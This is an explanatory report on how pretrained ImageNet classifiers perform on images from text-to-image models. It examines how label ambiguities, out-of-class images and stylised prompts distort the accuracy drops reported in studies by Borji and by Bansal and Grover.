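# How pretrained ImageNet classifiers handle AI-generated images

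## Image classifiers, image generators and what counts as an error

A pretrained ImageNet classifier is a neural network trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs to assign any picture to one of 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to computer keyboards. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or DALL-E 2, produces a picture from a written description. Researchers have tested classifiers on generated pictures since 2022, when the first tests used DALL-E 2 and Midjourney pictures from the web. They prompt a generator for a picture of some class and check whether the classifier, with no further training, returns that class.

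Reported accuracies range from above 90% to near 10%. The low figures partly reflect failures of the classifiers, and people can often name the object in pictures that classifiers get wrong. But a recorded error only means that the classifier's label differs from the one assigned to the image, which usually comes from a prompt that nobody has compared with the finished picture.

### From pixels to 1,000 scores

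A convolutional network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides a set of small filters across the grid, each a block of weights a few pixels wide. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The network sets negative sums to zero and passes the resulting maps to the next layer, which applies its own filters. Because the maps shrink from layer to layer, later filters cover more of the picture and respond to textures and parts of objects. The network learns these filters in training, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time to raise the score of the correct label on the training photographs.

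At the end the network boils the maps down to one list of numbers, the features. Inception v3, an older ImageNet network that matters again below, has 2,048 of them. A single linear layer turns the features h into a score for each class k, and a second formula turns the scores into probabilities:

s(k) = w(k)·h + b(k)

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(1000))]

The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability. The 1,000 probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no output for "none of these", so even television static gets a class. Multimodal language models answer in free text and can name things outside the 1,000 classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had to map such answers to the nearest class name before scoring them.

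### What the 1,000 classes mean

The outputs get their meaning from ImageNet's photographs, so it matters how the dataset's makers collected and labelled them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and defines each set. They scraped pictures from the web, often from the photo site Flickr, and automated tools gave each picture a preliminary label based on the text around it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then confirmed or rejected that label. ImageNet-1k, the version that classifiers use, followed in 2012. Besides the training set, it has 50,000 validation photographs, on which researchers normally report accuracy.

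The workers saw one proposed label at a time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many systematic errors to this design. The instructions told workers to ignore other objects in the picture. ImageNet also has 24 terrier breeds, and a non-expert who sees a terrier labeled as the wrong breed will probably accept the label. Because each picture has only one label, a classifier can also lose a point for correctly naming another object in plain view, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out.

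Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of photographs that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs show objects from several classes.

Correcting the labels raised the scores of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2 points, less than one would expect. On single-object photographs where the old and new labels agree, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, was right 93.8% of the time. Where the old label had been replaced, it matched the new one only 36.7% of the time. Those photographs are hard for everybody, but GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model that does worse than EfficientNetV2 overall, reached 46.1% on them. The likeliest explanation is that classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned its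 odd uses of words. Text-to-image models learn words from other data, so they may not share those uses.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture from text

Stable Diffusion is based on a method described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021). The method trains two networks in sequence. The first, an autoencoder, learns to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and to restore the picture from that grid. The second learns to remove noise. During training, random noise is added to compressed pictures in varying amounts, and the network learns to predict that noise. It also receives the caption, which a text encoder has converted into vectors. Cross-attention layers allow each region of the grid to use the words relevant to it.

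To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically for tens of steps. The autoencoder then turns the cleaned grid into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The procedure does not check whether the final picture contains the requested object.

Most users also turn up the guidance. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the network makes two predictions at each step, ε(z, c) with the prompt c and ε(z) without it, where z is the current noisy grid. The program combines them:

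ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

When the guidance weight w is 0, the prompt has its normal influence. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with this prompt from pictures in general, which makes the images cleaner and more typical. A hundred malamutes generated with a high w will therefore look rather alike.

### CLIP and FID

CLIP, one of two measuring tools used in nearly every experiment in this field, consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. To use it as a classifier, researchers write each class name as a caption and pick the caption whose vector lies closest to the picture's. Its accuracy then depends heavily on the wording. Kisel and colleagues (2024) report that OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation, recognised 0% of the photographs in the class "sorrel"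 under that name, which in everyday English means a plant, and 98% under "common sorrel horse".

Researchers also use CLIP's similarity score to discard generated pictures that don't fit their prompt. Borji (2023) notes in *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* that the score correlates strongly with human judgement. However, Stable Diffusion gets its text vectors from CLIP's text network, as Bansal and Grover (2023) explain in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*. If that network encodes "sorrel" as a plant, the generator may produce a picture of a plant and a CLIP filter may keep it.

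FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole sets of pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One passes both sets through Inception v3, collects the features, and computes the mean and covariance of each set. With m and S for the real pictures and m′ and S′ for the generated ones,

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(S + S′ − 2(S^½ S′ S^½)^½)

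A value of zero means that the two sets agree in mean and covariance, and lower values mean closer sets.

Strong guidance reduces the variety of generated images, and this shows up in FID. Ho and Salimans trained a diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with class labels in place of text, and varied the guidance weight w. With 256 sampling steps, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, then climbed to 21.53 at w = 4. Over the same range, the Inception score rose from 82 to 421. That score is high when an ImageNet network assigns each picture confidently to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. Strong guidance therefore made the set less like real photographs but made individual pictures easier for such a network to classify. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the guidance weight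 rose from 3.5 to 7.5. An experimenter's choice of w can therefore make a generated test set easier or harder for the same classifier.

A bad FID therefore does not show that the objects are hard to recognise. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance between Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures and COCO, a collection of photographs, into separate directions in feature space. The largest direction accounted for 24% of the distance and ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, with the generated pictures towards the simple end. If anything, a single subject helps a classifier that must give one label.

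### Measuring a drop in accuracy

Generated pictures are out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier, meaning they come from a different distribution than its training images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides such shifts into natural ones, which use unmodified images, and synthetic ones, which alter existing images by adding noise, blur or the like. Text-to-image pictures don't fit neatly into either group, because they are neither photographs nor altered versions of photographs.

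Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is the classifier's first choice; top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among its first five. Top-5 forgives a good deal when a picture contains several objects or when two classes are near twins, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Write A(f, D) for the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test set D, and D′ for the shifted set. The accuracy gap is

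AG = A(f, D′) − A(f, D)

and it is negative when accuracy falls.

The gap alone can mislead. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the better shifted accuracy and by far the larger drop. Their remedy is to ask what a standard classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would achieve on the shifted set, and to credit a model only with the excess. They call this effective robustness:

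ρ(f) = A(f, D′) − β(A(f, D))

β is a baseline fitted to 78 models trained on ImageNet in the standard way. As a made-up example, suppose β predicts 68% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 79% for one with 90%. The two models then have effective robustness of +7 and −3 points.

The fit is a straight line when both accuracies are on a logit scale, which converts an accuracy x to ln(x) − ln(1 − x) (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023). *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that adding more training images of the same kind moves a model along the line but not above it, and attributes CLIP's high effective robustness to the distribution of its training data.

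This is evidence about classifiers only if two conditions hold. First, the baseline must suit the test set. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular network had misclassified, and on it Taori and colleagues found a line with a sharp bend at that network's accuracy. Second, the labels must be right. Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap. If nobody has reviewed the labels of a generated test set, even an ideal classifier might show one.

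### Four sources of a recorded error

This report is about whether a classifier recognises the object in a generated picture. Detecting that a picture is generated is a separate task with its own literature, and success at one implies little about the other. For example, Borji lists merged fingers, mismatched earrings and wavy lines that should be straight among the signs that a picture is generated, but a picture with all of these can still show a clearly recognisable pair of sunglasses.

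The prompted class is the class named in the prompt, and it serves as the image's correct label. When a classifier's answer differs from the prompted class, the image may not show that class. Bansal and Grover, for instance, made 50,000 validation images by inserting class names into 80 caption templates such as "a photo of a dog", so each label was set before the image was generated. If the prompt names a computer mouse and the generator produces a bare desk, "desk" is the right answer but is counted as an error. An image like this, which doesn't show its prompted class, is an out-of-class image. Malformed objects are harder to judge, because someone has to decide how distorted a violin can be and still count as a violin.

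A label word can also mean something different in ImageNet than in ordinary English. The 2024 analysis by Kisel and colleagues gives many examples. "Crane" names two classes, a bird and a machine, and "maillot" names both dancers' tights and a bathing suit. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses. All the validation photographs of "canoe" show kayaks. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), which examined the wildlife classes, found that 92% of the "kit fox" pictures show young foxes of other species, because "kit" also means a young fox. In such cases, the generator can draw what the English word means and the classifier can use the label as it was used in ImageNet, yet the two disagree. New test sets that reuse ImageNet's class list have the same problem. For six such sets, none of them made with text-to-image models, Volkov and colleagues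 estimate label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet, based on pictures on which two strong models agreed.

A valid picture may show an object in a form or setting that is rare in the training photographs. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 single-label validation images as renditions (toys, drawings and other stylised depictions). EfficientNetV2 scored 79.0% on these, compared with 88.8% on single-label images overall. Surroundings also seem to matter. The same network's score fell by 24.6 points when the team cropped each image tightly around the object, though many of those crops are small, which must account for part of the drop.

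In the remaining case, the picture shows an ordinary view of the right object and the classifier gets it wrong. EfficientNetV2 misclassifies about 6% of the single-object photographs with undisputed labels. It would misclassify about the same share of generated images that matched those photographs in every respect, and attributing those errors to the generator would be a mistake.

### How much out-of-class images can hide

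Suppose a share q of the generated pictures is out-of-class and the classifier's accuracy on the valid ones is a. Suppose also that on the out-of-class pictures it happens to return the prompted class at a rate c. The recorded accuracy is then

R = (1 − q)a + qc

Usually c is close to zero, because a classifier is unlikely to label a bare desk "computer mouse", so R ≈ (1 − q)a. With q = 0.10 and a = 0.85, the recorded accuracy is 76.5%. If the classifier also scores 85% on ordinary photographs, the measured accuracy gap is −8.5 points, even though the classifier does just as well on generated images that show the requested object.

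The formula also limits how much of a drop in accuracy one can attribute to the generator's out-of-class images. Bansal and Grover found drops of up to 20 points on their generated validation images. For a classifier that starts at 85%, out-of-class images alone could explain a fall to 65% only if they made up 1 − 65/85, or about 24%, of the set. If people check the images and find that 10% are out of class, then a is about 72%, and the drop of about 13 points from 85% needs another explanation.

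Checking a sample gives only a rough estimate of q. If reviewers look at 200 random pictures and reject 20, the 95% interval for q runs from about 6% to 14%, so a recorded accuracy of 76.5% is compatible with 81% to 89% on valid pictures. Rejects also tend to cluster in certain classes. If a generator always draws the wrong subject for 50 of the 1,000 class names and every other picture is valid, q is 5%, but a check of only a few classes can miss the errors entirely or greatly overestimate q.

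## DALL-E 2 and Midjourney pictures collected from the web in 2022

By the summer of 2022, a few months after DALL-E 2's release, many people were posting its pictures on Twitter. Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, gathered 1,862 pictures made by DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, a competing text-to-image service, from Twitter posts and Google searches. They fall into 17 categories, including pizza, pretzel, tractor, elephant, clock, umbrella and vase. Borji left out pictures that clearly showed people's faces, in line with DALL-E 2's guidelines, and kept only good-quality pictures whose contents people could recognise.

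Because Borji chose from finished pictures, the labels don't depend on a prompt that the generator may have ignored. Out-of-class images should therefore be rare, at least if one reads the category names as ordinary English. However, nobody knows the prompts, and the study does not separate DALL-E 2's pictures from Midjourney's. People also tend to post striking or funny pictures, so a plain view of a wall clock is unlikely to appear on Twitter.

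### Ten classifiers and their scores

Borji ran ten ImageNet classifiers on these pictures. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012. Seven were later convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, DenseNet, ResNeXt, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception v3), and one, DeiT, was a transformer. The tenth was another ResNeXt. According to Facebook Research's *WSL-Images*, its developers first trained it on 940 million public images with about 1,500 hashtags that correspond to ImageNet's classes, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

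This last network did best by a clear margin, with about 60% top-1 and 80% top-5 accuracy. Borji compares these figures with 85.4% and 97.6%, given as the same model's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, but those two numbers seem to belong to a different network. Borji repeatedly names the model as ResNeXt-101 32x8d, for which Facebook Research lists 82.2% and 96.4%. The higher scores belong to the 32x48d version, which has more than nine times as many parameters. Measured against the 32x8d scores, accuracy drops by about 22 points for top-1 and 16 for top-5, rather than the 25 and 18 implied by the paper's figures. In the abstract, Borji uses a still higher reference, the 91% and 99% of the best ImageNet models of the day, so the gap reported there also includes the difference between models.

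Even 82.2% is an imperfect baseline, because it is an average over 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as the terriers, whereas Borji's 17 categories are mostly easy to tell apart. A better baseline would be the model's score on ordinary photographs of the same 17 categories under the same scoring rule, which the paper does not report. For categories whose names mean the same in ImageNet as in English, that score would probably be above 82%, which would make the true drop larger.

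Accuracy varied widely by category. All ten networks gave the right first answer for over 90% of the pretzel images, and all did well on tractors. But the best model scored below 40% on kite, turtle, squirrel, sunglass and helmet, with kite the hardest. Borji also measured the share of images in each category that every model got wrong, and found that the models consistently failed on kites and turtles. He concludes that the models share strengths and weaknesses, and that the shift between real and generated images depends on the category.

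Even a ten-year-old network could recognise a pretzel in these pictures, so any traces that DALL-E 2 and Midjourney leave in the pixels are not enough on their own to make a classifier fail.

### In ImageNet, a kite is a bird

The best model often mistook kites for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas. These mistakes would be strange for a hawk but are sensible for a toy on a string. ImageNet's "kite" class is for the bird, and there is no class for the toy. Borji's paper links to WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, where "kite" is between the water ouzel and the bald eagle. CSC's *WordNet* defines this sense of the word as any of several small hawks with long pointed wings, and *zero shot metadata*, a file of ImageNet class names for use with CLIP, has the entry "kite (bird of prey)".

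In ImageNet, "kite" means the bird of prey. If the pictures show toy kites, as seems likely from the errors, a perfect ImageNet classifier would score zero on them, because the 1,000 classes don't include toy kites. The closest class is roughly "parachute". A network would be marked correct only if it misclassified the toy as a bird, perhaps because of the sky behind it.

The mix-up also undermines the argument from shared failures. All ten networks choose from the same 1,000 classes, so if no class fits the object, all ten fail. These shared failures would appear even if the networks had no weakness in common.

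The kites distort the average only modestly, because each of the 17 equally weighted categories can move it by at most 5.9 points. Without the kites, the best model's average rises from about 60% to between 61% and 64%, depending on how many of its kite answers were counted as correct.

### Scoring by matching words

Several of Borji's categories are broader than ImageNet's classes, so his program splits the predicted label into words and counts a hit if one of them is the category name. For example, "wall clock" is a hit for "clock". A two-word name, such as "toilet seat", must appear exactly as written. The only exception to the word match is for rabbits, where "hare" also counts.

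Borji describes the result as an overestimate of the models' performance, but an underestimate is more likely for some categories, most clearly turtles. ImageNet has five turtle classes, and which of them count depends on the list of names that the program used. WekaDeeplearning4j's list has the entry "loggerhead, loggerhead turtle, Caretta caretta", which would be a hit because it contains the word "turtle". PyTorch Hub, which supplied the models, has a shorter list, *imagenet_classes.txt*, in which the same class is just "loggerhead" and would be a miss. "Terrapin" stands alone in both lists, so it would be a miss either way.

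It is unclear from the paper which list the program used. The paper links to the long list, but an example in the text has the predicted label "pick", as in the short list, where the long list has "pick, plectrum, plectron". The difference matters for any picture of a sea turtle, because ImageNet's only sea turtles are the loggerhead and the leatherback. A network that correctly labelled a picture as a loggerhead may have been marked wrong.

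Other categories have similar problems. The table applies the rule, as the paper words it, to both lists.

| Category | Hit under both lists | Hit under the long list only | Miss under both lists, though it can fit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | leatherback turtle, mud turtle, box turtle | loggerhead | terrapin |
| Elephant | Indian elephant, African elephant | none | tusker |
| Sunglass | sunglass | none | sunglasses |
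| Helmet | crash helmet, football helmet | gasmask | pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) |
| Mushroom | mushroom | none | agaric, bolete |

The sunglass row probably matters most. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate ImageNet classes whose photographs show the same thing, so a good network will divide its probability between them more or less arbitrarily. If only the singular counts, the network could lose around half of its top-1 points in the category. Top-5 accuracy would fall much less, because both names would usually be among the first five. The program may have accepted any label containing "sunglass", despite the stricter rule in its description, in which case this problem would not arise.

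The rule also counts some wrong labels as correct. It accepts "squirrel monkey" for a squirrel and, under the long list, "trailer truck" for a tractor, because "tractor trailer" is one of that class's synonyms. Such errors are probably rare, and squirrels were still among the five hardest categories. The word match can't explain the low squirrel score, because the name of ImageNet's only squirrel class, "fox squirrel", contains the right word. However, that class is meant for a single North American species, and its photographs may not represent squirrels in general well, let alone cartoon squirrels.

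Kite, turtle and sunglass have the most obvious label problems, and the best model scored below 40% on each. Without them, its average over the other 14 categories would be between 64% and 73%, still 9 to 18 points below its 82.2% on ImageNet. Labels in these three categories could therefore account for roughly a fifth to somewhat more than half of the drop. Scoring mushrooms, helmets and elephants more generously might shrink the remaining gap a little, but seems unlikely to close it.

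### Could people recognise the pictures?

Borji writes in the abstract that people recognise the generated images easily, which would make the remaining errors look like failures of the classifiers. But he reports no experiment in which people named the objects, and he writes in the introduction that pictures in the hard categories, such as kites, are hard for people too. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract or with his choice of only recognisable pictures. Perhaps most pictures were clear and the doubtful ones were in the hard categories, but checking this would require a recognition rate for each category, which the paper doesn't give.

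Borji writes that it is hard to tell whether the low scores come from flawed pictures or from classifiers that generalise poorly. His inspection of the pictures suggests the second explanation, and he proposes training a classifier on generated images as a further check.

A third possibility is that he collected unusually difficult pictures. The models often failed on drawings, unusual objects and images with more than one candidate for the main object. These difficulties are not unique to generated images; toys and drawings also lowered EfficientNetV2's score on ImageNet's own validation set. Separating the effect of the generator from the effect of the subject matter would require human-made drawings and odd photographs of the same 17 things. The study has no such comparison group, so much of its "large distribution shift" between generated images and photographs could be a shift between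 Twitter art and ImageNet.

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids ImageNet's class names, so ambiguous names such as "kite", which ImageNet uses for the bird, can't explain its result. Borji wrote 241 yes-or-no questions about 50 generated pictures and gave them to OFA, then the leading model for answering questions about images. OFA got 77.3% right, compared with 94.7% on VQA-v2, the standard set of questions about photographs. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55%. Borji acknowledges that his questions may have been harder, but he thinks the more likely cause of the drop is unfamiliar content, such as an astronaut on a horse. That content again comes from what people asked the generators to draw.

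### What remains of the 2022 results

The classifiers' successes are the most reliable results. "Pretzel" and "tractor" mean the same in ImageNet as in English, and all ten classifiers did very well on both. The best model's remaining drop in accuracy is probably also real for this collection of pictures, but its size is uncertain by about ten points and its cause is unknown.

The hashtag-trained network's lead also holds, since a scoring fault that affects one model will usually affect the others too. Borji attributes the lead to pretraining, which makes sense because social-media images surely include more drawings, toys and jokes than ImageNet does. This explanation also fits the finding that CLIP owes its robustness to its training data. But the ten models differ in architecture and size as well as in training images, and no pair of them isolates the effect of the hashtags.

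The low scores for kites and turtles are weak evidence of how well the classifiers recognize images until someone rescores the pictures with corrected labels. For kites, someone would have to drop the category or find pictures of the bird called a kite.

### D2O, the follow-up of 2023

*Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (Borji, 2023) presents a larger test set of 8,060 images in 36 categories, 29 of which overlap with ImageNet. Some of the images come from DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Borji made some of these himself and found others on the web, and he again kept only good ones ("no dog with three eyes!"). The rest are ordinary web images from Flickr and Google. He searched for particular countries, materials and decades, or for phrases such as "odd helmet", and also used Google's panels of sketches, clip art, neon signs and clay models. He says he favoured odd items.

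The same ten networks averaged about 30% top-1 and 50% top-5 on the 29 shared categories. The 60% from 2022 was the best model's score, so it isn't comparable to this 30% average. The best model was again the hashtag-trained ResNeXt, which again scored about 60% and 80%. DeiT came second among the ten, about 20 points behind in top-1 accuracy. A Swin Transformer, which Borji tested separately, reached 58.2% and 76.1% without any hashtag training, so a model can do comparatively well on these images without it.

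Borji also ran the ten networks on 11 categories of ImageNet-A, where they averaged only about 5% top-1 accuracy. D2O is easier because he did not choose its images by testing a classifier on them. He intended D2O to show average difficulty, but like ImageNet-A it does not, because he favored odd items.

Three annotators saw each D2O image with its proposed label and marked the label correct or incorrect. All three approved every label. Much the same procedure let wrong labels through in ImageNet. It also can't catch the kite problem, since anyone who sees a toy kite labeled "kite" will approve it. Kite was again the hardest category.

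Changes in scoring may also have affected other categories. D2O includes a table that maps its categories to ImageNet classes. "Sunglasses" now counts for sunglass, and "loggerhead" explicitly counts for turtle, but "terrapin" and "analog clock" are still missing, even though Borji notes that most of the clocks are analog. An appendix repeats the 2022 word-matching rule, which conflicts with the table because it would count analog clocks. Neither the table nor the rule includes hares any more. Rabbit and mushroom have replaced sunglass and helmet among the five hardest categories. The new treatment of "sunglasses" and "hare" could explain part of this change, as could the new pictures.

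D2O's main limitation as evidence about generated images is that the paper doesn't score them separately. If a share g of the images is generated, and a model's accuracy is G on those and W on the web images, its overall accuracy is

A = gG + (1 − g)W

The paper reports overall accuracy but not the share of images that are AI-generated, or the separate accuracies on generated and web images. If half the images were generated, an overall accuracy of 60% could mean 40% on generated images and 80% on web images, or the reverse. The FID of 45.2 between D2O and ImageNet's validation set also combines the two sources. It shows that the collections differ, but much of that distance could come from clip art and clay models rather than from AI generation.

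The pretzel results from the two studies hint at how much the choice of web images mattered. In 2022, all ten networks were right on over 90% of the generated pretzels. In D2O, the share of images that all ten got right was a little over 30% in the best category, toaster, so it was no higher for pretzels. If both figures refer to first answers, pretzels became far harder for the same networks when Borji added ordinary web images and looked for odd ones.

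## A generated copy of the ImageNet validation set

Borji selected his images from pictures made with other people's prompts. Bansal and Grover avoided both complications by generating their own set of 50,000 images, the same number as in the real validation set. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80 caption templates that CLIP's developers had used to test CLIP. They did not pick out striking or odd images or remove the generator's failures.

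### Accuracy on photographs and on generated images

Bansal and Grover ran six classifiers on the real and the generated validation sets. They then discarded every image in either set whose CLIP similarity to the caption "a photo of a [class name]" was below 0.3, and repeated the test. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Photographs | Generated | Gap | Photographs, filtered | Generated, filtered | Gap, filtered |
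|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 79.3 | 55.9 | −23.4 | 90.8 | 73.2 | −17.6 |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 88.5 | 66.2 | −22.3 | 94.4 | 82.3 | −12.1 |
| MaxViT-XL, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 88.3 | 68.6 | −19.7 | 94.5 | 79.9 | −14.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 | −17.2 | 90.7 | 78.4 | −12.3 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 68.3 | 71.9 | +3.6 | 83.1 | 85.6 | +2.5 |
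| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet and generated images | 80.4 | 89.0 | +8.6 | 91.0 | 97.0 | +6.0 |

The first row is the ordinary convolutional network, which is listed as ResNet-101 in the paper's introduction but as ResNeXt-101, a related design, in the results. It lost 23.4 points, more than the "up to 20%" in the abstract. The two large transformer-based models, ViT and MaxViT, scored 9 points higher than it on photographs but still lost about 20 points each on generated images. Fine-tuned CLIP was only 2 points better than ResNeXt-101 on photographs but 8 points better on generated images. This resembles the 2022 result for the hashtag-trained network, which was also trained on many web images besides ImageNet.

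CLIP without fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on the generated images than on photographs. Bansal and Grover consider this result somewhat circular, because the generator and the classifier both depend on how CLIP encodes the class names. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on photographs by 13 points and lowered its accuracy on generated images by almost 8. Some of that drop may be a new weakness on unusual pictures, and some may come from learning ImageNet's odd uses of words, but the overall accuracy figures don't show how much each contributed.

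The ResNeXt-101 in the last row had also trained on 1.3 million images made in the same way as the test images, and it returned the prompted class for 89% of the test images. If the generator sometimes drew something unrelated to the prompt, at random, training would not help a network guess the prompt. Such random failures can therefore make up at most about 11% of the set. This limit doesn't apply to consistent failures, because a network can learn them. If "kite" always produces a toy instead of the bird, for example, the network learns to label the toys as kites.

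The filtered columns are an unreliable measure of accuracy on valid images. The filter raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on real photographs from 79.3% to 90.8%, so it must remove many difficult pictures along with the wrong ones. It may also leave different mixes of classes in the two sets, because CLIP gives some class names a low score even on correct photographs.

### Twenty students and forty images

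Bansal and Grover recruited 20 computer science graduate students to check the images directly. The students saw 40 images from 10 classes without knowing where each came from. Ten were ImageNet photographs, ten were generated from text prompts, and twenty came from two methods that start from a photograph. For each image, the students answered whether it contained the intended class and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

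The students found the intended class in 96% of the photographs and 86% of the text-prompted images. Average quality was 4.5 for photographs and 4.2 for text-prompted images. In images that Stable Diffusion generated from a photograph alone, with no class name, the students found the class only 54% of the time, so they were evidently willing to report when it was missing.

If 14% of the whole generated set is out-of-class, ResNeXt-101's accuracy on the valid images is about 65% by the formula from the first section, still 14 points below its accuracy on photographs. With the same correction, the gaps for ViT, MaxViT and fine-tuned CLIP are 7 to 12 points. Out-of-class images would have to make up about 30% of the set to account for all of ResNeXt-101's drop.

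A sample of ten images is too small to rule that out. If one image in a random ten is out-of-class, the 95% interval for the out-of-class share of the full set runs from almost zero to about 45%. Using 20 raters makes the judgment of each image more reliable but doesn't enlarge the sample. The question also named the class, as ImageNet's own labelling task did, so raters could accept a picture showing the wrong sense of a word.

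### What the templates ask for

Of the 80 templates, 34 describe sketches, paintings, tattoos, graffiti, embroidery, origami, plush toys or an object "in a video game" rather than a photograph. Another 16 describe a poor photograph, such as one that is blurry, dark, pixelated or cropped, or whose subject is "hard to see". If Bansal and Grover used the templates equally often, only three in eight images came from a prompt for a reasonably normal photograph.

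The generator followed these instructions at least some of the time. Bansal and Grover computed the FID, averaged over classes, between several existing test sets and both their generated images and ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches of ImageNet's classes, was closer to the generated images (210) than to the photographs (248). So was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions (190 against 225). ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs collected in the same way as the original, was closer to ImageNet's photographs (179) than to the generated images (223).

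ImageNet classifiers struggle with sketches and renditions, whether people or AI models make them. Bansal and Grover trained a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet's photographs alone, and it scored 78.4% on the ordinary validation set, 42.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 25.0% on ImageNet-Sketch.

These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose ResNeXt-101 did as well on the generated photographs as on real ones, and suppose the 34 rendition templates were as hard for it as ImageNet-R was for ResNeXt-50. Its accuracy would be

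0.575 × 79.3% + 0.425 × 42.2% ≈ 63.5%

If 14% of the images are also out-of-class, this falls to about 55%, close to the measured 55.9%. Renditions and out-of-class images could therefore account for the entire drop, without any additional effect from the images being made by a diffusion model.

The close match is partly luck. The 14% is based on ten images, and Stable Diffusion may have produced something close to a photograph for many of the "a doodle" prompts, which would be easier to classify than ImageNet-R. Accuracy for each template would largely settle the question without new images, but the paper reports only totals. The errors on renditions are still real failures of the classifier, since people have little trouble recognizing a sketch of a violin, but finding them didn't require an image generator.

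### Class names that mean something else

The paper doesn't specify which list of class names went into the templates. The generator would get many of the ambiguous classes right with a list cleaned up for CLIP, but not with the raw names.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) shows that a class name alone can be a very poor prompt for generating ImageNet images. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers used the prompt "A photo of a [class name]" to generate 2,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another 2,000 with FLUX.1 (2024). For each class and generator, they set a CLIP score cutoff that about 98% of the generated images passed, then applied it to real photographs of that class. For "bicycle", 96.3% of the photographs passed the Stable Diffusion cutoff and 99.8% passed the FLUX.1 cutoff. For "admiral", the figures were 6.9% and 0.2%.

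ImageNet's "admiral" is a butterfly, but both generators presumably drew naval officers. An ImageNet classifier could label such a picture "admiral" only by accident. A CLIP filter would probably keep it, as with "sorrel", since CLIP recognised only 0.1% of the real admiral photographs in the same study. Most class names are less ambiguous. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) handles ambiguous classes by optimising an extra prompt token while leaving Stable Diffusion unchanged.

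### The same class names without a generator

A web search for a class name also returns pictures that nobody has checked against ImageNet's definition. In *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023) collected 50 Google images for each of several kinds of cat and ran pretrained classifiers on them. The classifiers did well on Siamese cats, Persian cats, lynxes and cougars, but both convolutional networks and transformers struggled with tabby, tiger and Egyptian cats. In everyday English, "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" can both mean a striped house cat, so the two searches probably return much the same animals, and a classifier cannot tell which query found them. Convolutional networks also did badly on "angora cat" and "leopard cat", which match none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The Angora in ImageNet is a rabbit, and the leopard is the big cat.

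Seven networks, including Inception v3 and three DenseNets, scored zero on every kind of cat. Lymperaiou and colleagues conclude that these networks can't classify the images. A mistake in preparing the images or matching the labels seems more likely, since Inception v3 and a DenseNet classified Borji's pretzels well. Because the study covers only cats, with 50 images per query, it is mainly useful for showing that class names alone can produce very uneven scores.

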